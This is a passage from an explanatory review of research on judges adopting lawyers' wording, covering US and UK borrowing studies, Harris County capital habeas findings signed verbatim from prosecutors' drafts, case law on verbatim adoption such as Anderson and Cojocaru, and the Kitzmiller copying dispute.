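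Feldman's model also leaves out the length of the brief. Collins and colleagues included it and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of length was associated with 37 percent more overlap, a larger effect than either of their quality measures had. A longer document has more sentences that can match. If weak briefs also tend to be short, Feldman's index will partly reflect the effect of length.

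Two studies of the UK Supreme Court offer evidence from outside the United States, although they measure borrowing from the court below instead of from briefs. Bowie, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Court Influence on High Courts*, compared 548 of its judgments from 2009 to 2019 with the Court of Appeal judgments under review. On average, about 9 percent of the Supreme Court's language came from the lower court, roughly twice the American figure for borrowing from lower courts, even though the researchers counted only matches of ten words or more. They suggest that familiarity explains the high rate, because most cases come from a single court whose 38 judges work in the same city as the twelve justices and are often their former colleagues. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't test it.

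In that study, neither the reading ease of the lower court's judgment nor its use of the passive voice predicted how much the justices borrowed. In *A bottom-up approach to lower court influence on the Supreme Court*, Bowie, Masood and colleagues then used the text-analysis program LIWC to test other features of the prose in 510 of these pairs. The justices borrowed more from judgments written in a more analytical style, which in LIWC means formal and structured. The predicted amount more than doubled between the least and the most analytical judgments. The justices borrowed less from judgments with more emotional language, and the model predicts almost no borrowing from the most emotional ones.

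The researchers also expected the justices to prefer confident writing, but certainty had no statistically significant effect, possibly because of how it was measured. They used the 2022 version of the software, which measures "certitude" with a word list that includes "really", "actually" and "of course". The software's developers say such words often reflect bravado, and a careful judge can be certain without using any of them.

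Together, the features in this model account for about 7 percent of the variation in borrowing, so style is at most a small part of the explanation. Still, the finding on emotion has support from the United States, where Hazelton and Hinkle found that amicus briefs with less emotional language had more influence on the text of opinions. They also found that briefs written at about the reading level of a college graduate resembled the Court's opinions most closely, while simpler and harder briefs resembled them less. Judges may be more likely to reuse prose that already sounds like their own.

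### Repeating what others have said

Supreme Court opinions share more language with amicus briefs that repeat what the justices have already read. This is despite the Court's rules, under which an amicus brief should offer something new and one that doesn't "burdens the Court". Collins and colleagues measured how much of each amicus brief also appeared in the brief of the party it supported. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 30 percent more overlap between the amicus brief and the opinion. The equivalent figures were 9 percent for repeating the lower courts and 5 percent for repeating other amicus briefs on the same side.

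Collins and colleagues explain this with research on persuasion. People tend to rate a claim as more likely to be true after hearing it several times, even without new evidence. A justice who meets the same argument in a lower court's opinion, a party's brief and an amicus brief may therefore find it more convincing.

Shared quotations are a simpler explanation. An amicus brief that quotes the key sentence of a statute will score high both for repetition and for overlap with the opinion, even if no justice read it. Collins and colleagues give this problem as one reason for including repetition in their model. But they also treat repetition as evidence of persuasion, and a single coefficient can't separate persuasion from the effect of shared sources.

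They also found that the more an opinion overlapped with the parties' briefs and the lower courts' opinions, the more it overlapped with amicus briefs, by 25 percent for each standard deviation. They suggest that some opinions get less effort and borrow more from all their sources, but opinions that contain many standard quotations would produce the same pattern.

Hazelton and Hinkle measured similarity by word counts instead of matched phrases and also found that briefs with less novel language and fewer novel citations resembled the opinion more. The pattern is more reliable because it doesn't depend on one program's settings. But this finding doesn't show what causes the resemblance, since shared quotations also raise similarity scores. A better test would remove every quotation from the documents and check whether repeated arguments still reappear in the lawyers' own words.

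They also estimated the effect of improving every feature of one side's briefs that lawyers can control, including their number, length and citations and the experience of the people who wrote them. When all these features moved from low values to high ones, the predicted similarity to the majority opinion rose from about 0.2 to 0.96 on a scale that ends at 1. This estimate is hard to take literally, because it would mean that almost none of the opinion's vocabulary was the Court's own. Few real cases have a side that is strong in every respect, and more and longer briefs will contain more of the words that the Court uses even if nobody copies from them.

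### Agreement, votes and the winning side

Other things equal, the winning brief's overlap with the opinion is 1.9 percentage points higher than the losing brief's. This is one of Feldman's larger coefficients, but it is small compared with the average overlap of 9.55 percent for all briefs. If opinions took most of their matching text from the argument the Court accepted, the gap would be much wider, so most of the overlap must come from material that the losing brief also supplies.

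The gap is also more likely an effect of the justices' earlier vote than a cause of it. Sometimes an opinion shares more with the losing brief. Feldman reports that in these cases the loser often had the more experienced lawyer, and he gives the Solicitor General's defeats as a prime example.

The UK results suggest even less connection between borrowing and agreement. Bowie and colleagues expected the justices to borrow more from judgments they upheld, but found no significant difference. They describe *R v. Gnango*, in which two teenagers had a gunfight and a bullet killed a bystander. The Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal and restored the murder conviction of the teenager who had not fired the fatal shot, yet its lead opinion took nearly 12 percent of its language from the Court of Appeal's judgment. The opinion stated that its account of the facts came "almost verbatim" from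 the lower court.

In the United States, opinions overlap more with briefs when the decision is unanimous. In Feldman's model, overlap is a further 0.7 points higher for briefs on the winning side of a unanimous case, and 0.8 points lower for briefs in five-to-four cases. He expected this, because justices who agree have less wording to negotiate. In a divided case, the writer has to satisfy every member of a narrow majority and answer a dissent, which leaves less room for text from a brief. In the UK, whether the Court of Appeal had been unanimous made no difference to how much the Supreme Court borrowed.

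Political agreement has little effect on copying. Feldman compared the direction of each brief, liberal or conservative, with the voting record of the justice who wrote the opinion. A match added half a percentage point of overlap. Collins and colleagues found 4 percent more overlap for each standard deviation of agreement, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their result just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06), even with a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction and is therefore easier to pass.

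Neither UK study found an effect of ideology. Bowie and colleagues take this as a sign that a career judiciary with merit-based appointments keeps politics out of opinion writing. They may be right about British judges, but they classified each judge by the party of the prime minister at the time of the appointment. Because the prime minister has little say in who is appointed, that party is a poor measure of a judge's politics, and a study using it would find no effect even if one existed.

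### Prominent and complicated cases

The studies agree that the justices share less language with briefs in important cases. Feldman counted a case as politically prominent if the New York Times reported the decision on its front page the next day. Briefs in those cases scored 1.4 points lower. Briefs also scored 0.7 points lower when the Court struck down a law or overturned one of its own precedents, and a quarter of a point lower for each additional legal provision or issue involved.

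Collins and colleagues measured a case's importance by how much the justices talked at oral argument. Each standard deviation of additional talk was associated with 31 percent less overlap with an amicus brief. Their measures of importance and complexity are too closely correlated (0.88) to show which was responsible. Overlap with each brief was also 19 percent lower when a case had more amicus briefs.

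The UK Supreme Court usually sits in panels of five but uses seven, nine or eleven justices for cases of great public importance. Its five-member panels took about 9.1 percent of their language from the court below, and its larger panels took about 6.8 percent. Hazelton and Hinkle used other signs of importance and found a similar pattern in the US Supreme Court, whose opinions resembled the briefs less when the lower court had written a long opinion or received amicus briefs.

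This is probably the best evidence that judges copy to save effort, since judges who do so should stop when they think a case deserves more time. But the result may be partly arithmetic, because important and complicated cases tend to produce long opinions, which lower the overlap score for the same amount of copied text. None of these models controls for the length of the Supreme Court's own opinion. Larger panels and more amicus briefs also give the judge more to draw on, which could reduce the share from any one source even if the judge worked no harder.

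More direct tests of workload give the effort explanation less support. Bowie and colleagues found that UK justices borrowed no more in years when the court decided more cases, and that justices in their first two years borrowed no more than their colleagues. The caseload test is weak because the study covers only about a decade. A better test would compare how much the same judge copies in busy and quiet months.

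Having more law clerks could reduce copying by leaving more time for original drafting, or increase it by adding people with a reason to start from the briefs. Feldman expected additional clerks to reduce copying by drawing on a wider range of sources. In his main model, each additional clerk per justice lowers overlap by 0.08 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the version that enters the five quality measures separately, the drop is 0.2 points and statistically significant. This evidence is weak because the result depends on how writing quality is entered in the model. The number of clerks also grew over the decades Feldman studied, so its apparent effect may reflect other changes over that period, including in the length of opinions.

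### Older judges

US federal judges can serve for life, and their median age reached 70 in 2023, according to Maryland Today's *America's Graying Judiciary* (2024). The political scientists Ryan Black, Ryan Owens and Patrick Wohlfarth studied whether federal appeals court judges rely more on other people's text as they age. The researchers' reasoning is also about effort. As people get older, they tend to process information more slowly and use mental shortcuts more, and copying from a brief is a convenient shortcut.

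ABA Journal's *How federal appeals judges' opinions change as they get older* describes a study that compared the signed opinions and orders of 42 appeals judges with the parties' briefs. The judges had all taken office after 1975 and were between 40 and 88 when they wrote. Older judges' opinions resembled the briefs more in general vocabulary and contained more verbatim copying, though the difference in verbatim copying was smaller. The researchers call the overall effect systematic but modest.

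The chapter *Cognitive Aging, Law Clerks, and Party Briefs* in their later book (2024) covers far more judges, using over 370,000 opinions by about 2,430 judges to analyze clerks and briefs. Older judges' opinions were again more similar to the briefs and copied more from them verbatim. Judges' opinions also varied more in style as the judges aged, which the researchers take as a sign that clerks were writing more of them. If so, clerks may have done some of the additional copying. Wohlfarth told Maryland Today that the results suggest older judges "are not doing enough original thought or writing".

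That conclusion goes further than the evidence. ABA Journal notes that the researchers gave other possible explanations for the results from the 42 judges. Experienced lawyers may know how to write for judges who have been on the bench for decades, and older judges may be better at recognizing a sound argument. Judges appointed in earlier periods may also have copied more throughout their careers. Comparing a judge of 80 with a judge of 50 in the same year also means comparing people who learned the job in different decades.

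Following each judge over time would deal with that objection, but the effects of aging would then be mixed with those of changes in the courts. A judge who turned 75 in 2015 had seen courts move from paper to electronic briefs, which made copying much easier at any age. Because age is the current year minus the year of birth, a regression can't separate the effects of age, current year and birth year without a further assumption.

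Two other findings suggest that decline with age may not fully explain copying. On the appeals court in Washington, D.C., judges of about 75 took an average of 101 days to send a draft opinion to their colleagues, against 46 days for judges of about 50. If older judges copy to save time, they are still slower. *Aging, Retirement, and High-Skill Work Performance* (Ash and MacLeod, 2017) found that older judges on state supreme courts produced as much work as younger ones between 1947 and 1994, although their writing style differed and other courts cited them less. Ash and MacLeod did not measure copying, but older judges could keep up their output by getting more help from clerks and briefs.

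### The factors compared

The sizes below are percentage points of the opinion's text unless marked otherwise. "SD" stands for a rise of one standard deviation.

| Factor | Direction | Estimated size | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor General wrote the brief | More copying | +4.0 as a party's lawyer; +2.5 as amicus | Strong for the pattern; trust is only one possible reason |
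| Experienced lawyer or respected group | More | +0.2 for each doubling of experience; +0.5 for respected groups | Fairly strong |
| Clear writing, short sentences | More | Amicus briefs: +13% per SD for clarity, +6% for short sentences | Moderate in the US; no effect of readability in the UK |
| Analytical prose | More | More than doubles from lowest to highest | One UK study |
| Emotional prose | Less | Falls almost to zero at the highest levels in the UK | Moderate; US and UK results agree |
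| Confident prose | No clear effect | Not significant | Weak; doubtful measure |
| Repetition of other sources | More | +5% to +30% per SD | Strong for the pattern; shared quotations may explain it |
| Longer brief or lower-court judgment | More | +37% per SD for amicus briefs; about +10 from shortest to longest UK judgment | Strong, but partly mechanical |
| Shared ideology | Slightly more, or no effect | +0.5 for parties' briefs; +4% per SD for amicus briefs | Weak |
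| Winning side | More | +1.9 | Good for US briefs; upholding the lower court has no clear effect in the UK |
| Agreement among the justices | More | +0.7 for the winner's brief if unanimous; −0.8 for both briefs if 5–4 | One large US study |
| Prominent or complex case | Less | −1.4 for front-page cases; −2.3 for large UK panels | Strong for the pattern; longer opinions may explain part of it |
| More clerks | Unclear | 0 to −0.2 per clerk | Weak; depends on the model |
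| Older judge | More | Modest | Moderate for the pattern; weak for cognitive decline as the cause |

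## When judges sign a draft written by one side

The Supreme Court studies measure how much of a lawyer's wording survives in opinions that justices and their clerks write. A trial judge, however, can adopt a lawyer's entire document by signing the last page. Verbatim adoption usually involves proposed findings, and it makes one side's account of a dispute the court's own. Appeal courts must then accept much of that account, even when they have good reason to doubt that the judge read it.

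### Harris County's death penalty cases

The best evidence comes from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a death sentence and a first appeal, a Texas prisoner can file a state habeas application, which usually depends on facts the jury never heard. Prisoners often claim that their trial lawyer failed to look for evidence of brain damage or childhood abuse. The trial court decides the facts and recommends an outcome to the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court. Under a 1995 statute, both sides must first file proposed findings for the judge to consider.

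Steiker, Marcus and Posel set out to examine every such case in the county since the statute took effect (*The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, 2018). They requested files from two state archives and the county clerk, then compared the findings that judges signed with the prosecutors' drafts. Judges had signed more than 200 sets of findings, and enough paperwork survived to compare 199. They excluded eight in which prosecutors had not asked the judge to deny relief, leaving 191 contested sets.

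In those cases, prosecutors proposed 21,275 findings of fact and conclusions of law, and judges adopted 20,261 of them (95 percent) word for word. They adopted 183 of the 191 sets whole. In 167 of these, the judge didn't change the heading, so the court's official findings still carry a title such as "State's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law". In the other 16, the judge made only cosmetic changes, such as a new title or a different order. Judges recommended denying relief in 185 cases and wrote something of their own in two of them.

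The 95 percent figure understates how passive most of the judges were. They adopted 183 sets whole, so almost all of the roughly 1,000 proposals they changed or rejected must come from the other eight sets. Of the 40 judges whose complete record Steiker and colleagues could trace, 34 had adopted every proposal in every case.

A high adoption rate doesn't by itself prove that the judges weren't thinking, because many of the claims may have been weak and a judge who agrees with a sound draft has little reason to rewrite it. But these drafts often contained more than a hundred statements, many of them disputed, and a judge who checked them all would normally want to change a few. The judges also had little evidence of their own to check the drafts against. The researchers could confirm only 25 live hearings, and in most other cases the judge seems to have chosen between conflicting written statements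 without seeing anyone questioned.

One of the researchers, James Marcus, also represents Anthony Medina, a prisoner in the study, and used the same data in Medina's defense. Marcus, Schepers and Graf (2018) explain in *Amended Petitioner’s Brief Regarding Exhaustion and Other Procedural Matters* that an earlier version of the count had 190 complete adoptions in 198 proceedings. Removing the uncontested cases left the rate at 96 percent. The researchers clearly favor one side, but their counts come from court files that the state's lawyers can check.

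### Signs that a judge did not read the draft

The timing of the signatures is harder to explain as simple agreement with the drafts. One judge adopted 105 findings the day after prosecutors filed them. Another signed 169 findings the day they were filed, although the record included a four-day hearing. Judge Denise Bradley signed the prosecutors' draft in a case that wasn't hers, ten days before the prisoner's lawyers filed theirs, and later withdrew it as "signed in error". On another set of findings, a judge wrote, "I think I've previously signed this".

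A judge may have received a draft before it was filed, so filing dates can understate how long the judge had to read it. This must have happened in Roger McGowen's case, where the judge signed the findings six days before prosecutors filed them. In another file, Steiker and colleagues found a sticky note in which a prosecutor asked a clerk not to send the draft to the judge and added, "I will give judge a copy". If some judges did have extra time, it was because prosecutors were dealing with them privately.

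Copied mistakes are better evidence. Medina claimed that his lawyers had barely prepared for his trial. For example, they never obtained the jail records that showed his good behavior. His lead lawyer later swore that this was strategy, because juries "are typically not impressed" by such evidence. But the trial transcript shows the same lawyer telling the jury that Medina had caused no problems in jail, until the prosecutor objected that nothing in the record supported this. The judge adopted all 254 of the state's findings, which repeatedly relied on the lawyer's affidavit as "credible."

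The findings also misspell the name of Medina's other lawyer, Jack Millin, as "Mullin". So does the lead lawyer's affidavit, although he had tried earlier cases with Millin. Steiker and colleagues conclude that the prosecutor wrote both the affidavit and the findings that credited it.

Steven Butler claimed an intellectual disability, which would have barred his execution. The judge rejected the claim, relying largely on the state's psychologist, George Denkowski. After a disciplinary case, Denkowski agreed to stop evaluating death row prisoners for intellectual disability, and the Court of Criminal Appeals sent Butler's case back for the judge to reconsider. The judge asked only the prosecutors for new findings. They deleted the word "credible" from at least nineteen references to Denkowski's affidavit but kept the conclusion, and the judge signed again. The higher court accepted the result,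 though two of its judges dissented.

Some judges did read what they signed. Judge Mary Lou Keel, who adopted all eight sets of findings that prosecutors gave her, once crossed out references to a cell search in two of the findings.

Steiker and colleagues attribute the practice partly to workload. Harris County trial judges have no law clerks, and the county sent more than 50 people to death row between 1999 and 2003. Saving effort may be one reason judges copy, but it can't alone explain why they nearly always adopted the prosecution's draft. The judges run in partisan elections, and at least 37 of the 47 in the study had worked for the district attorney. Many were also reviewing trials they had presided over. In three confirmed cases, a judge adopted the prisoner's draft. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that these judges copied from whichever side they favored, which was seldom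 the prisoner's.

### From a lawyer's draft to a binding fact

An Alabama court sentenced Doyle Hamm to death in 1987 for killing a motel clerk. Cohen (2016), in *The Death Penalty Case Where Prosecutors Wrote the Judge's 'Opinion'*, describes how Hamm's new lawyers later argued that the jury should have heard about his intellectual deficits, seizures and head injuries. The state attorney general's office drafted an 89-page order rejecting the claim and submitted it on a Friday in 1999. The judge signed it the following Monday and left the word "Proposed" in the title. The order dismissed the new evidence as "cumulative", meaning that it repeated what the jury already knew, although the jury had never heard it. Hamm's trial lawyer had called two witnesses at sentencing and finished in 19 minutes.

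State and federal courts relied on the order for years. The state argued that it didn't matter who wrote the order, because Hamm had not shown that anything in it was wrong. At a federal appeal hearing, Judge Adalberto Jordan asked the state's lawyers whether they would be "hollering" if the judge had signed 89 pages from the defense. Jordan then joined his two colleagues in ruling against Hamm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

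Cohen also cites a 2003 study that found Alabama judges had denied relief in 17 of 20 recent capital cases by signing orders that prosecutors wrote. He first thought only Texas and Alabama used such drafts for long, substantive rulings, but the Death Penalty Information Center notes that his articles that year also found prosecutor-written decisions in six other states.

Everyone who handles such an order can hold someone else responsible for checking it. The prosecutor, as an advocate, expects the judge to check the draft. The judge can expect an appeal court to catch any errors. The appeal court defers to the judge because the judge supposedly weighed the evidence firsthand. If the judge only signed the draft, no impartial person has checked whether the findings are true.

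Higher courts apply less demanding tests. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals gives "almost total deference" to findings of historical fact that have support in the record. In a 2002 count by the Texas Defender Service, cited by Steiker and colleagues, the court adopted the trial court's findings and conclusions without revision in 92 percent of the cases examined. It has been more demanding when a trial judge rules for a prisoner. After a five-day hearing in Eric Cathey's case, the judge adopted his proposed findings. The higher court rejected them and remarked that the judge had signed on her last day in office, although it had accepted several denials of relief that departing judges signed in their final days.

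A state prisoner can then ask a federal court for review through habeas corpus. But under the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, the federal court must presume that the state court's factual findings are correct unless the prisoner rebuts them with clear and convincing evidence. If the state court decided a claim "on the merits", the federal court can grant relief only if the decision contradicted or unreasonably applied settled Supreme Court law, or depended on an unreasonable view of the facts given the evidence before the state court. A wrong finding can therefore stand if it was not unreasonable.

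Prisoners have argued that a judge who only signs a draft has not decided the merits. Schepers and Marcus made this argument to the Supreme Court for Medina in their January 2025 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. They object to a rule of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, under which "on the merits" means only that the state court ruled on the substance of the claim instead of a procedural point. In that court's words, the phrase "does not speak to the quality of the process". They contend that some other federal appeals courts ask whether the state judge considered the evidence. The petition is advocacy, but the Fifth Circuit has applied its rule broadly. In Ray Freeney's case, the trial judge signed the prosecutors' supplemental findings before Freeney had filed his own, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping* reports that the Fifth Circuit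 deferred to the state court's findings.

Federal courts have sometimes rejected copied findings despite the deference they owe them. Martin Draughon said he had fired above a crowd while escaping from a robbery, and he offered an expert's statement that the fatal bullet showed signs of a ricochet. A Harris County judge signed the state's findings that his evidence was not believable, without holding a hearing. A federal court held one, found facts that contradicted those findings, and overturned the conviction. To win, Draughon needed evidence strong enough to show that the state court's decision was unreasonable. Many prisoners whose claims are better than the state's answer won't have evidence that strong.

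### How courts tell whether the judge decided

American appeals courts have for decades criticized judges who adopt one side's draft verbatim, but they often let the judgment stand. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* collects rulings on the practice, including many in which the court does both.

The rule goes back at least to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1964). El Paso had bought another pipeline company, and the government sued to undo the merger. After the trial, the judge announced that El Paso had won, told its lawyers to "Prepare the findings and conclusions and judgment", and said he would not write an opinion. They drafted 130 findings, and he adopted them all. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that although the findings did not come from the workings of the judge's mind, they were "formally his" and would stand if the evidence supported them. The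 government still won, because the Court thought the findings irrelevant to the main issue.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the modern rule in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A woman who had applied to run a city's recreation program sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge wrote a short memorandum with his essential findings, asked her lawyer to expand it, and let the city respond at length. His final findings differed considerably from her lawyer's draft. The Supreme Court warned that lawyers who already know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that findings are the trial judge's own even when adopted verbatim, and that an appeal court can reverse them only if they are "clearly erroneous". So when the evidence allows two reasonable views, the trial judge's choice stands.

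The judge in *Anderson* had done nearly everything a careful judge could do with a lawyer's draft, and the Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were his "own considered conclusions". The Court didn't need to address verbatim adoption to decide the case, but it announced a rule on it anyway. That rule has since benefited judges who sign drafts unread, although the Court announced it while approving a much better procedure.

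The justices came closer to the problem in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010). Lawrence Jefferson, on death row in Georgia, had suffered a severe head injury at the age of two. A psychologist who examined him before trial recommended tests for brain damage, but his lawyers never ordered them. They later testified that the psychologist had told them further investigation might be a waste of time. In a sworn statement, the psychologist denied this. The state judge privately asked the state's lawyers to draft the opinion, without telling Jefferson, and adopted it word for word. It credited the trial lawyers and discussed the statements of a witness who had never testified. (A Georgia trial judge has since signed a lawyer's draft that relied on invented cases.)

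The Court said it had never decided whether a judge may lawfully adopt one side's draft verbatim when the judge asks for it privately, when the other side has no chance to respond, or when the draft contains signs that the judge may not have read it. It left the question open in *Jefferson* and sent the case back. Midpage's *Lawrence Jefferson v. GDCP Warden*, a summary of the 2019 appeal, describes many errors in the adopted order and attributes the private request to the judge's clerk. The pre-1996 law governed the case. Like the current law, it presumed state findings correct, but it listed eight exceptions, including one for an inadequate fact-finding procedure. The lower federal courts refused to presume the findings correct, and Jefferson won a new sentencing. The 1996 law dropped those exceptions, so prisoners with newer cases have a harder argument.

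Some lower courts distinguish findings of fact from opinions. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004, reprinted by LLRX), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states refused to accept a ruling that was essentially a copy of the winning side's proposed opinion. The court wrote that an opinion is "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". Under this approach, a judge may borrow a lawyer's list of facts but has to supply the explanation. This distinction is hard to apply in habeas cases, where a finding that a defense lawyer made a strategic choice often settles the claim.

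Canadian and English courts ask more directly about the judge's thinking. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), the trial judge had awarded $4 million to a brain-damaged child and his mother. By ABlawg's count, he copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from their lawyers' submissions, wrote 40 himself, and mixed the two in the other seven. The provincial appeal court held, by two to one, that copying on this scale was in itself strong evidence that he had not thought independently.

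The Supreme Court disagreed. It presumes that judges do their job and sets a judgment aside only if the copying would convince a reasonable person that the process was fundamentally unfair, because the judge did not engage with the evidence and arguments or did not decide the case impartially and independently. The Court took the trial judge's rejection of some of the family's arguments as a sign that he had considered the case. It then reviewed the merits of the decision and left only one doctor liable, for failing to obtain informed consent.

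England's Court of Appeal decided *Crinion v IG Markets* in the same month. A spread-betting firm had sued customers over trading losses, and the judge built his judgment from the electronic file of the closing argument by the firm's lawyer. About 94 percent of the words were the lawyer's. The appeal judges called this "thoroughly bad practice" but upheld the result because they were satisfied, after reading the judgment closely, that the judge had dealt with the customers' main arguments. Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, observed that computers had made such copying "seductively easy" and also embarrassingly easy to prove. The English test resembles the Canadian one, but the English court relied more on whether the judgment answered the losing side's arguments.

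Under all these tests, courts have to infer what the judge was thinking from what the judge signed. In *Andre v. Bendix*, another case in LLRX's collection, a federal trial judge adopted 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including typographical errors and references to numbered facts that were not in his decision. He had also made 94 changes, so the appeal court was certain that he had read it. It still ruled against him because the resulting findings were inadequate.

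A judge's edits to a draft are useful evidence only as long as judges have no reason to fake them. Steiker and colleagues warn that if Texas required "independent" findings, judges could make small changes to the state's draft and present it as their own. The findings in Dexter Johnson's case are already titled "The Trial Court's Findings of Fact", but a line-by-line comparison showed that they matched the prosecutors' draft in substance and repeated a numbering mistake. If judges had to explain in their own words why the losing side's best evidence failed, they would find it harder to comply without reading the file.

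### In defense of signing a lawyer's draft

Most proposed orders don't involve the death penalty, and many are useful. Lawyers who have worked on a case for years can cite the transcript page where a witness gave a date, while a judge working from notes may get the date wrong. A trial judge with a full docket and no clerk may have to choose between a lawyer's detailed draft and a ruling of a few lines, and the draft gives an appeal court more to check. Maine's highest court wrote in *Gordon v. Cheskin* (2013) that asking the parties for draft orders is "good practice". It upheld an order that took its terms for contact with a child from one parent's draft, because the judge had independently written several pages of findings.

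The defense of this practice is strongest when both sides submit drafts before the judge rules. Each lawyer has some reason to be moderate, because an exaggerated draft may push the judge toward the other side's. The side that eventually loses can also show the judge how an opposite ruling would look. Texas law requires this exchange. The Harris County judges who signed before the prisoner's draft arrived gave up its main benefit.

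Defenders also point out that the judge has often already ruled from the bench and only wants a lawyer to write up the ruling. An earlier ruling is good evidence that the judge chose the outcome, but it may show very little about the reasons. In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), a Maine judge asked the winner for findings without explaining why that side had won. The state's highest court sent the case back because the evidence was too long and conflicting for the lawyer to have guessed the judge's reasoning. The judge in *Anderson* avoided this problem by writing a short account of his main findings before he asked for a draft, which probably took a small fraction of the time a full opinion would have.

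### Kitzmiller and the argument over a percentage

The best-known dispute about a copied ruling arose from *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005). Parents in Pennsylvania sued a school board that had required teachers to tell biology students about intelligent design, the idea that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. Judge John Jones heard six weeks of evidence without a jury, then ruled in a 139-page opinion that intelligent design is not science and that the policy violated the constitutional separation of church and state.

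A year later, John West and David DeWolf of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, compared the opinion with the parents' proposed findings. They reported that 90.9 percent of the 6,004-word section on whether intelligent design is science matched them verbatim or nearly so. Wesley Elsberry, a biologist and critic of intelligent design, ran his own software comparison and got 66 percent for that section and 38 percent for the whole opinion. The two figures for the section probably differ because the methods allow for different amounts of rewording.

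Defenders answered that both sides had filed proposed findings and that judges ask for them to use them. A local bar association president said that a judge may adopt all, some or none of them. Under *Anderson*, this is correct for findings of fact. *Bright*, which bound Jones's court, is less favorable to him, because the section he copied was also the core of his explanation. But the judge in *Bright* had adopted essentially a whole opinion from one side, while Jones wrote much of his opinion himself, left out many of the parents' proposals, and had watched the scientists testify.

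West and DeWolf had a better argument about a specific passage. The parents' lawyers had confronted the biochemist Michael Behe, a witness for the school board, with a stack of publications on the evolution of the immune system. The lawyers' draft said that Behe dismissed these as not "good enough", and so did the opinion. According to the transcript, Behe denied that this was his objection and said the articles addressed a different subject. Jones may have thought that Behe's answer amounted to the same thing, but a reader of the opinion would not learn about the denial. No appeal court considered the point, because voters had replaced most of the school board before the ruling and the new members did not appeal.

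## Whether copying makes the reasoning worse

The omission of Behe's denial in *Kitzmiller* is the kind of mistake that critics of copying fear. If Jones had written that passage from the transcript, he might have noticed the denial. But the parents' lawyers had also given him an organized account of six weeks of evidence, and he might have made more mistakes without it.

Copying could improve an opinion. A specialist who has spent months on a case will often state the law more accurately than a judge with hundreds of other cases, and a judge who borrows the routine parts has more time for the hard ones. As Richmond notes, lawyers' drafts also help busy courts decide cases quickly. But copying could also make an opinion worse, because the judge adopts the lawyer's errors and omissions without having to write out the argument, which might have exposed them. The Harris County findings that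 contradicted the trial record show that this can happen, but not how often, or whether judges who write alone do better. No published study seems to isolate the effect of copying on the quality of an opinion, though researchers have tested parts of each hypothesis.

### Precedents that neither side cited

If judges relied on the briefs for their law as well as their wording, most of the precedents they cite would come from the briefs. Bennardo and Chew (2019), in *Citation Stickiness*, checked this for the federal appeals courts. They took the first 25 suitable cases of 2017 from each of the 13 courts, 325 in all, and included only signed, published opinions in cases where only the two sides had filed briefs. They then compared the cases cited in each opinion with those cited in the briefs.

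At least one side had cited 49 percent of the 7,552 cases cited in the opinions, but the share varied widely between appeals. In one environmental appeal, the lawyers had mentioned only two of the 33 cases the court cited. In an insurance appeal, all 11 were in the briefs. The courts cited only 16 percent of the 23,479 cases in the briefs, and only 38 percent of those that both sides had cited.

Online research doesn't explain these figures. Thomas Marvell, whose work Bennardo and Chew summarize, found nearly the same proportions at a state supreme court in the early 1970s, where 48 percent of the authorities in opinions came from the lawyers. The US Supreme Court may rely more on briefs. William Manz found that about 67 percent of the decisions cited in its majority opinions in the 1996 term had appeared in a party's brief. Nearly all the studies of copied wording concern that court, so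 they may overstate how much appeals courts rely on briefs.

The result suggests that someone at the court, often a clerk, usually does independent research. Several of the clerks Marvell interviewed said they hardly used the briefs, or used them only as a starting point. This counts against the idea that appeals courts simply choose between the two sides' briefs.

But a new citation doesn't always mean a new idea. Ten or twenty cases may state the same rule, and the lawyers and the court may each pick a different one. Bennardo and Chew cite a test in which identical searches of six legal databases returned hardly any of the same cases in the top ten. A judge could also copy a lawyer's paragraph and replace the citation with a more familiar one. The count treats a case that decides the appeal the same as one cited in passing, and some opinions may contain more citations than they need. The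 fifth of opinions with the most citations, about 48 each, took 45 percent of them from the briefs, while the fifth with the fewest, about eight each, took 60 percent.

A higher percentage of citations taken from the briefs is not clearly better or worse. Bennardo and Chew point out that a court could take every citation from the briefs because the lawyers had found all the relevant law, or because the lawyers had cited irrelevant cases and the court was too lazy to look further.

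### What a weak brief leaves out

Trial judges usually have less help and more cases than appeals courts. Moss (2013), in *Bad Briefs, Bad Law, Bad Markets*, studied what happens in trial courts when a lawyer fails to mention the law that would help the client. He looked at employment discrimination suits in which the employer asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends the case without a trial, and relied on the "same-actor" defense. This defense holds that a manager who was willing to hire someone probably didn't fire that person out of prejudice.

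The defense has well-known weaknesses. For example, a manager may discover a prejudice only after working with the person. In the New York and Midwestern federal courts Moss chose, some judges had accepted the defense and others had firmly rejected it, so a worker's lawyer always had cases to cite in reply. In 74 of the 102 cases, the lawyer cited none. Some lawyers instead relied on rulings from the 1970s and 1980s that discouraged summary judgment in discrimination cases, although the Supreme Court had changed the law in 1986. Moss suspects these lawyers copied from old briefs.

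Workers whose lawyers cited none of the helpful cases lost 59 of the 69 motions that judges decided, while the others lost 12 of 27. Moss cautions that the briefs may not have caused this difference, because lawyers who write badly probably also choose weak cases.

He draws a stronger conclusion about the judges' reasoning. Only 31 of the decisions discussed the same-actor defense. Judges accepted it in 18 of 21 decisions (86 percent) when the worker's lawyer had not cited the contrary cases, and in 3 of 10 (30 percent) when the lawyer had. Moss argues that weak briefs therefore push the law toward employers, even after one allows for who won. His own counts, arranged by result, don't support this well:

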